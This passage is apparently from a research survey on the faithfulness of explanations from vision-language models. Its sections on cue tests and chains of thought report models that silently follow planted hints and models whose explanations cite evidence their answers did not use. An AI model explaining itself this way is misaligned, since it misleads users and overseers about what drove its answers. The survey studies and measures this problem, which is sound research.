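The generator in the last row scored worst on e-SNLI-VE, where the hypothesis is the sentence to be checked against the image. This was expected, because the generator had no access to the answering model's features. On VQA-X, however, it easily beat the generator that had only those features. Ambsdorf suspects that VQA-X is too small for its large number of possible answers. Another likely reason is that agreement on question words is easy to achieve. Almost any model that processes "What sport is pictured?" will depend heavily on "sport", whether or not it is connected to the answering model.

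One of Ambsdorf's highest-scoring examples has the same weakness as the surfing case. The full version of e-UG answered "snowboarding", and both the answer and the explanation drew mostly on the snowboarder and the board, which gave an image score of 0.97. The explanation also mentioned snow, although the snow in the image had contributed almost nothing. The model had probably learned that sentences about snowboards tend to mention snow.

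### One model for the answer and the explanation

The NLX-GPT model that Sammani and colleagues presented in 2022 has no separate answering module to align explanations with. They call the model faithful because of this design. Unlike Wu and Mooney, they did not compare attributions for the answer and the explanation.

The NLX-GPT paper proposed two automatic tests. In the first, explain-predict, a language model guesses the answer from the question and the explanation. The shortcut system could pass this test. On VQA-X, the language model guessed correctly for 77.8% of NLX-GPT's explanations, compared with 86.4% of the human ones.

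The second test checks for stock explanations. Given a question such as "Is this a healthy meal?", a retrieval model finds five or ten images that suit it. NLX-GPT answers the question for each image and explains its answer, and sentence embeddings are used to measure how similar the explanations are. On VQA-X the average similarity was 0.48 with five images. Sammani and colleagues give no figure for human explanations or for other systems, so it is hard to tell whether 0.48 is good. This test comes closer to measuring faithfulness than explain-predict does, since an explanation that never changes with the image can't describe how the image affected the answer. But if the answer ignores the image too, a stock explanation could still be faithful.

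NLX-GPT's explanations were clearly more similar to the references, with a CIDEr of 97.2 on VQA-X against 88.8 for the best version of Wu and Mooney's system. Most of that lead came from extra training on image captions, without which NLX-GPT scored 89.2. The caption training seems to have made the explanations more human-like, while generating the answer and explanation together contributed little.

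### Contrastive training

Lai, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Faithful Natural Language Explanation Using Multi-Level Contrastive Learning in VQA*, looked through cases where NLX-GPT had answered wrongly and found three kinds of error:

- The explanation doesn't lead to the answer. Asked "Is it summer?", the model says yes, because people are skiing and snowboarding.
- The explanation misdescribes the image to suit the answer, as when the model calls the water calm "because there are no waves".
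- The explanation doesn't change when the question does. The model answers "towels" both for what is above the toilet and for what is above the mirror, with the same remark that they are terry cloth and rectangular.

Their system, MCLE, builds on the same kind of language model but reverses the order, so that it writes "because … so the answer is …". They also added contrastive learning, which trains a model to give matching items similar internal representations and mismatched items different ones. For an item y, its correct match x and a set of wrong matches x̂, the loss is

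L_CL = −log [ exp(sim(x, y)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(x̂, y)/τ) ]

where sim measures the similarity of two representations and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences. MCLE uses this loss in three ways:

| Item | Correct match | Wrong matches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image, question and explanation | The right answer | Other answers |
| Explanation and answer | The image and question | The same question with images that go with a different answer |
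| Explanation and answer | The objects and words that contributed most to the answer | The input with those objects and words masked |

The method in the last row, from Lai and colleagues, is close to Wu and Mooney's idea and even uses a modified Grad-CAM to find the contributions. But Lai and colleagues use the contributions only for training and don't report how well the finished system's explanations match them.

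Its scores rose on everything they did measure. On VQA-X, MCLE had a CIDEr of 106.7 and answered 87.7% of questions correctly, against 97.2 and 83.1% for NLX-GPT. Three evaluators judged whether each explanation was consistent with its answer, on the four-level scale from the *e-ViL* study, and the average was 80.8 out of 100 compared with 70.2. They found that 17.1% of MCLE's explanations failed to lead to the answer, down from 22.2%, and that 15.7% conflicted with the image, down from 20.3%. (Human scores from different papers are hard to compare. For explanations of correct answers, Sammani and colleagues report a rating of 83.2 for NLX-GPT, while Lai and colleagues list 73.7.)

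Lai and colleagues present the evaluators' scores as a measure of faithfulness, but the scores measure whether an explanation is consistent with the answer, which is part of plausibility. A system that has learned to avoid contradicting its answers may be just as unfaithful as before, and its mistakes will be harder to notice.

Putting the explanation first could matter most for faithfulness, because it allows the explanation to affect the answer, but this change made the smallest difference to the ratings. Without it, the average fell only from 80.8 to 79.4, whereas leaving out the comparison between images lowered it to 77.6. Putting the explanation first also doesn't guarantee that it affects the answer. The model has the image and the question from the start, so it could compute "surfing" internally before it writes "because". It also learned to write its reasoning from VQA-X explanations,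 whose writers already knew the answer.

Ambsdorf describes a stricter design by Camburu and colleagues for text tasks, in which a separate model predicts the answer from the explanation alone. Information missing from the explanation therefore can't influence the prediction, but the design doesn't show how the first model arrived at the explanation. On e-SNLI, which has three possible answers, this lowered accuracy by only about a quarter of a percentage point. In a later study on CoS-E, which has more possible answers, both accuracy and the quality of the explanations fell significantly. MCLE avoids this loss by letting the model use the image when it answers, but this means that information missing from the explanation can influence the answer.

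### Systems from 2025 and 2026

*Adversarial Attacks on VQA-NLE* (2025) shows how fragile explanations from these systems can be. Asked why a woman on a ski slope is "wearing" goggles, one system answered that they protect her eyes. When "wearing" was changed to "using", it answered "to photograph" and explained that she was using a camera. As a remedy, the researchers had GPT-4o write a short statement of relevant knowledge for each question and fine-tuned the system with that statement as extra input.

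They report that this made explanations more consistent under rewording, but they measured consistency with BLEU and similar metrics against the human references. A system that is more consistent in this sense is more useful, but not necessarily more faithful. The strange sentence about the camera may have accurately described how the system interpreted the word "using".

Li, Vosselman and Yang (2025) are concerned about faithfulness because models sometimes answer correctly while focusing on irrelevant parts of the image. Their system also has an alignment loss of the form 1 − cos, but it compares internal features from the answering part with features from the language model that writes the explanation, not the contributions of particular objects. On their own dataset, adding this loss raised answer accuracy from 72.3% to 75.0% and BLEU-4 from 15.1 to 17.0. Their combined score for text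 and boxes rose only from 59.0 to 59.2. All these figures measure agreement with reference answers, sentences or boxes, so the paper doesn't test whether the model relies on relevant parts of the image when it answers correctly.

They also tried having the model generate the answer and explanation as one string, as NLX-GPT does. Accuracy was 70.4%, compared with 74.8% when a separate classifier chose the answer, so they kept the two steps separate. In that respect, the system is closer to PJ-X than to NLX-GPT.

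| System | CIDEr on VQA-X | Evidence offered for faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wu and Mooney, filtered and aligned | 86.7 | S_f and the LIME score |
| NLX-GPT, Sammani and colleagues | 97.2 | The design, and two tests that don't examine how the model reached its answer |
| MCLE, Lai and colleagues | 106.7 | Human ratings of consistency with the answer |
| Li, Vosselman and Yang | 98.4 | None beyond similarity to references |

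The three later papers all list Wu and Mooney's CIDEr as 88.8, which is the score of the version trained on all the human explanations, without the filter or the alignment loss. This is the system's highest-scoring version, so the comparison is fair, but it leaves out the faithfulness training the system is known for. None of the three papers reports S_f or the LIME score for its own system.

In 2026, Indrehus and colleagues returned to measuring faithfulness, with their system for scanned pages. The system relies on restriction instead of alignment: it draws a box on the page and reads the answer only from an enlarged crop of that box. It learns its heatmap of relevant areas by imitating the relevance scores of a document search model, and its box placement by imitating the position of the answer's text on the page. Because nothing outside the box can affect the reading of the answer, the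 box faithfully shows where the system read it, whatever the system was trained to imitate.

The heatmap has a weaker guarantee because the part that places the box can also use the rest of the page. Indrehus and colleagues therefore tested the heatmap by hiding the areas it marked as relevant, which lowered accuracy from 34% to 28%.

Restriction currently lowers accuracy. On the larger of two document datasets, the system answered 61% of questions correctly, while an unrestricted model of the same family answered 80%. The main problem seems to be where the system places its boxes. On the smaller dataset, it scored 0.43 with its own boxes and 0.87 when given correct ones, compared with 0.77 for the unrestricted model. This score gives partial credit for near-matches in spelling. Better placement could therefore recover much of the lost accuracy.

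However, this system doesn't produce a human-like sentence, and its approach suits documents much better than photographs. The answer to a question about a form is usually printed on it, so a box around the right words is nearly a complete explanation. But the word "surfing" appears nowhere in the photograph of the surfer. A system given only the area inside a box around the man, his board and the wave must have used something in that box, but a user wouldn't know whether it had recognised the board or just the breaking water.

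## Testing whether explanations match the model's computation

If a system computes its answer only from the part of an image inside a box, the box is guaranteed to contain what the answer was based on. A written explanation has no such guarantee, so researchers test it by changing the input and checking whether the answer changes as the explanation implies.

Suppose a system answers "surfing" and explains that the man is riding a wave on a surfboard. The image is then edited so that the man sits in a kayak instead, with the sea unchanged. If the system relied on the surfboard, its answer should change to "kayaking". A system that relied only on the breaking waves would still answer "surfing", which would be evidence against its explanation.

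An unfaithful explanation may cite a feature that didn't affect the model's answer, or omit one that did. Editing the cited features can reveal only the first error. To find omissions, researchers add a misleading cue to the question or image and check whether the explanation mentions it.

### Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing

Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, automated the editing of cited features. Their method, EDCT, has four stages:

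1. The VLM answers a question about an image. A follow-up prompt then asks for the reason in five or six sentences, based on the most important visual feature.
2. A language model lists the visual concepts that the explanation cites, such as a car or its red colour.
3. For each concept, the language model writes an editing instruction, and an image editor carries it out while changing as little else as possible. In one example from the prompt, a VLM calls a man a doctor because of his stethoscope, and the instruction replaces the stethoscope with large red headphones.
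4. The VLM answers the same question about the edited image and explains its new answer. A language model acting as judge compares both with the editing instruction.

The judge gives two marks, each 0 or 1. The Prediction Change Score (PCS) is 1 if the new answer is logically consistent with the edit. The NLE Concept Consistency score (NCC, where NLE stands for natural language explanation) is 1 if the new explanation reflects the edit, for example by no longer citing the stethoscope. With k concepts, the Counterfactual Consistency Score (CCS) is

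CCS = (1/k) Σ PCS_i × NCC_i

A VLM that changes "doctor" to "sound engineer" but still mentions a stethoscope therefore scores 0 for that concept.

Ding and colleagues tested five VLMs on 120 items from OK-VQA, a dataset of questions that need outside knowledge. They picked questions likely to produce descriptive explanations.

| Model | PCS | NCC | CCS (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.44 ± 0.12 |
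| Pixtral 12B | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.50 ± 0.09 |
| InternVL3-14B | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.56 ± 0.04 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL-7B | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.56 ± 0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.67 ± 0.04 |

Even the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, failed about a third of the time. Its lead over the open models is less certain, because the score depends on the judge. It scored 0.67 when Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the concepts and judged the results, but only 0.56 when Qwen3-235B did both. Changing the image editor affected the score much less. The paper recommends using the more powerful language model, but this comparison can't rule out that a Gemini judge favours a Gemini VLM.

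### What a failed or passed test means

The 2025 paper treats a cited concept as faithful only if altering it predictably changes the output. This is too strict when several clues support the same answer. For example, a VLM might say that a man in a white coat is a doctor and cite his stethoscope. If the VLM repeats "doctor" after the stethoscope is replaced with headphones, the stethoscope might still have influenced its original answer, because the coat alone could be enough to keep the answer the same.

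In 2026, Ding and colleagues relaxed this rule. Their example is a VLM that identifies a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen. If an editor removes the headlights, the VLM can still answer "car" and pass the test, as long as its new explanation doesn't cite headlights. The relaxed rule is fairer, but it makes the test easier to pass for the wrong reason. A VLM that never used the headlights, and just describes whatever car parts it can see when asked for an explanation, would also pass.

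Failed edits can also make the scores wrong. The 2025 judge compares the VLM's responses with the editing instruction and doesn't look at the edited picture, so if the editor leaves the stethoscope in place, a VLM that correctly reports it loses marks. The 2026 version adds an automatic check that outlines the object and requires the edit to change more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline and fewer than 30% of those outside it. An edit that fails is retried once and left out of the scores if it fails again. On 128 edits, the check agreed with two human annotators 90% and 95% of the time about whether the edit was valid.

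The new benchmark has 300 questions: 160 from OK-VQA, 80 about driving scenes and 60 about spatial relations. Gemini 2.5 Flash again did best, with a CCS of 0.60, while five open models scored between 0.44 and 0.57. Spatial questions were the hardest for every model. Answers generally adapted to the edits better than explanations did. For Gemma 3-27B, 62% of answers but only 46% of explanations were consistent with a single edit. In one case, the editor replaced a racket's strings with a solid surface, and the VLM gave the same answer and still cited the strings.

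The VLM may have answered from its expectations about rackets, or it may have misread the solid surface as strings. If it misread the surface, the sentence about strings is false, but it could still faithfully describe what the answer depended on. Misreading is a realistic possibility, since in a small side experiment with 48 driving images, Qwen3-VL-8B gave the right number of wheel axles for 69% of the original images but only 34.5% of the edited ones. Nemitz and colleagues argue that benchmarks for chains of thought have a related problem, because when every question has a correct answer, researchers can't tell unfaithful reasoning from the effects of a hard task. They avoid this by asking when to call an apple red, a question for which each model sets its own rule.

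Two annotators also scored 100 edited cases by hand. They agreed with each other on 88, and EDCT's score matched theirs on 83 of those. This is good evidence that the judge detects inconsistent responses, but neither the judge nor the annotators had access to the VLM's computation.

### Comparing what the answer and the explanation depend on

Researchers with access to the model can compare the inputs that matter for its answer with those that matter for its explanation. Wu and Mooney's S_f score does this for objects in the image, and Ambsdorf built a benchmark of three scores on the same idea. One of them, Attribution-Similarity, modifies S_f to also cover the words of the question.

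The other two scores also remove parts of the input. An attribution method ranks the image features or question words by their contribution to the explanation. If m(x) is the probability of the original answer given the full input x, and r_k is the top k% of the ranking, then

NLE-Comprehensiveness = average over k of [m(x) − m(x without r_k)]

NLE-Sufficiency = average over k of [m(x) − m(r_k alone)]

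where k is 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because the answer collapses without the inputs behind the explanation. It should have low sufficiency, because those inputs are nearly enough to produce the answer. Here is an example with invented probabilities and a single value of k, in which the explanation draws on the surfer and the board:

| | Whole image | Surfer and board removed | Surfer and board alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
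| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System that uses the board | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Shortcut system | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.70 |

Ambsdorf also applied these scores to the versions of e-UG. The generator that got no features from the answering model should have scored as the least faithful, but it had the best sufficiency score for words on both datasets. On VQA-X, it scored 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the full system. The three scores also hardly agreed, with no correlation between different scores reaching 0.2 across individual explanations. At most one of them can be a good measure of faithfulness here, and the experiment doesn't show which.

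The same generator's explanations scored as well as the full system's on similarity metrics for VQA-X, with a METEOR of 21.6 against 20.6 and a BERTScore of 86.6 against 86.4. But they often contained details with no basis in the image. For a picture of someone on a horse, the systems had to judge the sentence "A person is at a diner, ordering an omelette." The full system explained that a person can't ride a horse and order an omelette at the same time. The generator without the features wrote that a person can't be at a diner and at a restaurant at the same time.

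In *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) compared answers and explanations from four open VLMs, each with seven billion parameters. They used Shapley values, which measure an input's contribution as the average change in the output when that input is added to different combinations of the other inputs. Their score, CC-SHAP, compares how much each word and image patch contributes to the answer and to the explanation. It is 1 if the contributions are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Most of the VLMs scored lower than text-only language models.

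They also measured how much of the total contribution came from the image:

V-SHAP = Φ_I / (Φ_I + Φ_T)

where Φ_I is the sum of the absolute Shapley values of the image patches, and Φ_T is the same sum for the text. The text contributed more than the image in every task. However, the image's share was significantly larger for explanations than for answers, and the difference was larger still for chains of thought. A VLM's explanation may therefore describe visible evidence that its answer hardly used, and a reader who checked the explanation against the picture would find nothing wrong.

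Parcalabescu and Frank argue that tests that edit the input and compare outputs measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because they don't examine the model's inner workings. They note that such tests have given the same models scores from 0% to 100% on the same data. The criticism also applies to EDCT. CC-SHAP gets closer to the computation, but Ambsdorf's toy models show that two computations can depend on the same inputs and process them differently.

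### Cues that explanations leave out

Planted cues make failures easier to interpret because researchers know what changed the answer. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) uses 100 questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera, such as a pillow in a red box or a desk in a blue one. Some cues are in the text, like "Hint: According to me, the answer is (B)" or asterisks around an option. Others are in the image, like a hint written on it or a thicker box around one object.

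Each question had two versions, one where the cue favoured the right answer and one where it favoured the wrong one. The difference in accuracy between the versions shows how strongly the cue influenced a model. For questions where the model's answer changed with the cue, GPT-4.1 sorted the chains of thought into those that described relying on the cue, those that mentioned but dismissed it, and those that never mentioned it. Only the first group counted as faithful.

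Models trained to reason with reinforcement learning, such as o4-mini and Gemini 2.5, described using cues far more often than the other models, whose rate was close to zero. But even these models mentioned image cues less often than text cues. OpenAI provides only a summary of o4-mini's reasoning, so some mentions may have been lost. Many reasoning chains also contradicted their own answers. One described a refrigerator as looking smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. Such an inconsistency can alert a reader that something outside the written reasoning affected the answer.

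Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, examined whether models that mention cues more often are also better at resisting them. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colours of polygons and kept 50 scenes that it got right without cues. When marks on the image endorsed a wrong answer, the model chose that answer 44 times, and 40 of those explanations mentioned no cue. When they added a misleading text hint, the explanations mentioned cues more often, but the model also made more errors. It chose the wrong answer 49 times, and only six explanations mentioned neither cue.

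Most of the 49 explanations also mentioned only one of the cues. The text hint appeared alone in 35, and the marks on the image appeared in only eight. The model may have failed to recognise the marks as a suggestion, or it may have recognised them and not reported them. When asked to state its visual evidence and mention any cues, the model had no silent failures on 40 matched scenes, down from six, but it still followed the cues 39 times.

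Rahimiakbar and colleagues also tested three commercial models from 2026 with both cues present, again on questions the models had answered correctly without them:

| Task | Model | Followed the cues | Followed them without mentioning either |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Art style and visual similarity | GPT-6 Luna | 19 of 22 | 19 |
| Art style and visual similarity | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 19 of 21 | 4 |
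| Polygon colours | GPT-6 Luna | 12 of 34 | 6 |
| Polygon colours | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 15 of 36 | 2 |
| Polygon colours | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20 of 42 | 0 |
| Recoloured photographs | GPT-6 Luna | 0 of 48 | 0 |
| Recoloured photographs | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 49 | 0 |

The samples are too small and the procedures too varied to rank the models, none of which is its company's strongest. The table does show that the problem still exists in recent commercial systems and depends heavily on the task. GPT-6 Luna completely ignored the cues on recoloured photographs but nearly always followed them without saying so when comparing art styles.

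A cue test can prove that an explanation omits a cue the model used, but not that the rest of the explanation is faithful. A model could follow the cue, mention it, and then add visual reasons that had no effect on its answer.

### Changing the reasoning instead of the image

Researchers can also alter a chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) tests models whose reasoning mixes text with visual information from the image. Altering the text changed their answers significantly, but altering the visual information barely did, so the visual information apparently had little influence. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) reports a similar lack of dependence on the image itself, with accuracy falling only marginally when researchers hid up to 75% of the visual evidence.

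An answer that changes with the text doesn't prove that the model followed the reasoning, because the text may simply give an answer away. Rahimiakbar and colleagues checked this on 50 recoloured photographs with misleading cues. They gave Qwen2.5-VL different pieces of text to continue from:

| Text supplied | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| Its reasoning from the version with cues | 3 of 50 |
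| Its reasoning from the version without cues | 30 of 50 |
| Only its answer from the version without cues | 38 of 50 |
| Its reasoning from the version without cues, with the answer removed | 1 of 50 |

The answer alone worked better than the reasoning, and the reasoning was useless once the answer was removed from it. A test of this kind therefore needs a control in which the model is given only the answer. The result doesn't show that visual reasoning never matters, because the text left after removing the answer was mostly generic remarks about how to approach the question.

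### Checking a chain of thought against the image

Some research on "faithfulness" doesn't test whether explanations match the model's computation. In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) measured the "visual faithfulness" of reasoning chains. A judge model describes the image, then splits the chain into steps and labels each one as perception or reasoning. "There is a dog by the door" would be perception, and "so somebody probably lives here" would be reasoning. The judge marks a perception step as faithful if the image supports it. This measures visual fidelity step by step. It closely resembles He and colleagues' score, but a chain of thought gives the judge many more claims to check.

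The best judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, agreed closely with two human annotators when telling perception from reasoning, scoring 0.93 on 300 samples, where 1 is perfect agreement. For whether a step was true of the image, agreement was 0.69, which the paper describes as acceptable. The scores also showed that correct answers often followed false descriptions, and that accurate descriptions sometimes led to wrong answers.

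Uppaal and colleagues also used the judgements to improve the chains. When a detector finds a false perception step, the model rewrites that step and continues from there. This made the descriptions more accurate without lowering answer accuracy. But the researchers point out that a model can go straight from its internal features to an answer, bypassing the written chain. A chain could therefore pass every visual check and have no effect on the answer. Conversely, if a model mistook a bag for a dog and answered accordingly, "There is a dog by the door" would fail the check even though it correctly reported the perception behind the answer.

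### Whether plausible explanations tend to be faithful

Very few studies measure plausibility and faithfulness together. *VISFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) does so for VQA, but its explanations are weights on image regions, not sentences. It defines plausibility as the rank correlation between the model's weights and reference weights that mark the relevant objects. It measures faithfulness with sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores, which are based on how the model's confidence changes when only the most heavily weighted regions are kept or when those regions are removed.

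The analysis used four million predictions about computer-generated scenes of simple objects. When an explanation was highly faithful, the answer had about a 90% chance of being correct if the explanation was as plausible as possible, and about a 12.5% chance if it was as implausible as possible. For unfaithful explanations, plausibility was essentially unrelated to accuracy.

This makes sense because weights on relevant objects are a good sign, and weights on irrelevant ones a warning, only if the weights show what the model used. Users therefore have a strong reason to want faithful explanations, since a convincing explanation helps them tell right answers from wrong ones only if it is faithful. The result doesn't show that plausible explanations are usually faithful. The study also didn't measure what people find convincing, because its reference weights came from the program that generated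 the scenes.

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, studied written explanations, but in text-only models. They used activation patching, which copies internal states from one run of a model into another. In one of their examples, two girls are in a room with blue curtains, and the model has to say whether it follows that the curtains are red. The procedure is:

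1. Run the model on the original text and save its internal states.
2. Change "blue" to "red", which should change the answer from no to yes, and run the model again.
3. Repeat the "red" run, but replace the state for one word at one layer of the network with the saved state from the "blue" run.

If the patch makes the original answer more likely, that state carried information the answer depended on. The size of the effect is

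effect = p(original answer, "red" run with patch) − p(original answer, "red" run)

Repeating this for many words and layers produces a grid of effects for the answer, and the same procedure produces one for the explanation. The Causal Faithfulness score is the cosine similarity of the two grids. Unlike CC-SHAP, it covers the model's layers as well as its input. Yeo and colleagues also argue that Shapley values can mislead because computing them involves running the model on strange combinations of words. In one comparison, they changed the words that decided the answer. SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, then gave those words above-average importance in 12% of cases, compared with nearly 95% for activation patching.

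They tested six versions of Gemma 2 on 100 examples per task and had GPT-4o rate the plausibility of the explanations on two of the tasks. Plausibility and Causal Faithfulness were positively correlated on both. Larger models and those tuned to follow instructions tended to do better on both measures, so general ability could account for much of the correlation. The correlation therefore doesn't show that the more convincing of two explanations from the same model is the more faithful one.

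Yeo and colleagues urge caution because of the small sample. GPT-4o's ratings are another reason for doubt, because one of its six rating questions was whether the explanation accurately reflected the model's decision-making, which GPT-4o had no way of knowing. The scores also depend heavily on the faithfulness measure. On a task about spotting illogical statements, the smallest untuned model scored −0.06 for Causal Faithfulness but 0.82 for CC-SHAP.

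Neither study found that explanations must become less faithful as they become more plausible, and the definitions don't require it. The two aims must conflict only when the system answers for a poor reason, as the shortcut system does. The remedy in that case is a system that answers for better reasons.

An explanation can read like a human's without matching the model's computation, even when the model's real reason for its answer is a good one. This is because a sentence about the surfboard scores well in human ratings and in comparisons with human-written explanations, whether or not the surfboard influenced the answer.
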